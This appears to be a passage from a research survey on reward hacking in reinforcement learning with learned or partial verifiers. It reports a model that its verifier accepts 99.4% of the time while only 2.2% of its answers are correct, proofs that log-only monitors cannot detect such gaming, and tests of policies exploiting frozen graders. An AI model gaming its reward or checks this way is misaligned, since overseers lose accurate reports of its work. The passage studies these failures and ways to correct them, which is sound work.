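Moya and colleagues then tested a small language model on a task that required replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only part of the answer. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct, 30% accepted but wrong and 40% rejected responses, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning on the verifier's reward. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final responses, but only 2.2% were correct. This is the clearest separation of reward from correctness among these runs, and they averaged their curves over five random seeds. However, they designed the task to produce this separation. Accepted wrong answers were as common as correct ones in the initial training mixture, and every prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass.

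Their theory also explains why better analysis of the log would not have helped. Consider two hypothetical worlds with the same verifier, starting model and training procedure, where every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Correctness never affects the training, so the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients have the same distribution in both worlds. Moya and colleagues proved that no monitor using only this record can distinguish the two, and that no automatic correction based on it can guarantee fewer wrong accepted answers without losing correct ones. Runs A and B were a small example of the first result.

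The proof assumes that the log contains no information about correctness beyond the fixed verifier's verdicts. Co-training can break this assumption. Training a grader on true labels for the policy's own answers adds information about correctness to the log, which is why the earlier bound on accuracy was possible. Hong and colleagues' grader adds only some of this information, because its wrong examples come from an assistant model.

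To restore the missing information, Moya and colleagues audited some accepted responses by obtaining true correctness labels for them. Their correction lowers the probability of the wrong responses they found. Before applying it, they remove the part of the update that would change the reward, so acceptance keeps growing at the same rate and any fall in wrong accepted answers becomes an equal rise in correct ones. The exact guarantee requires the audits to cover all the wrong responses the policy produces. In the experiment, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses gave 95.2% correct on test prompts, nearly as good as the 97.2% from auditing them all. Because the audited labels enter training, they no longer provide an independent check on those responses.

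### Best-response tests in these runs

Kirchner and colleagues' attacks on each round's grader, described earlier, are the most deliberate best-response test in this group of papers. Their grader training also comes close to the opposite test, which trains a new grader against frozen policies, because the reset grader trains on solutions from the policies of earlier rounds.

Hong and colleagues ran half of such a test, though they did not describe it that way. They trained a policy against a frozen copy of the grader from before co-training. That run collapsed, which shows that the initial grader was exploitable. Their main analysis does not include the same run against the final grader, so co-training may have succeeded because the updates removed the grader's weaknesses, or because the policy did not have enough time to exploit any one version. A second frozen run with the final grader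 would distinguish between these explanations.

The corresponding question applies to the policy in the imitation runs. There is a partial answer for a student that had not improved, which Zhu and Wang's most heavily trained discriminator separated from the teacher almost perfectly. A discriminator trained from scratch could still tell the student that reached 76.6% from the teacher, because the object can land on the plate without exact imitation of joint positions. Conversely, as Zhu and Wang acknowledge, a student could match the joint positions and still miss the plate, because they contain no information about the object.

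All these curves come from researchers evaluating their own methods, usually with one or two models. Zhu and Wang say that complete logs of their individual test trials and records of the exact settings they ran are not currently available. The choice of tasks also limits the evidence. Researchers can plot correctness beside reward in arithmetic or robot control because a program computes correctness at every step. Learned graders matter most for tasks where no such program exists, and for those tasks the only check in these papers was another language model's evaluation of a story.
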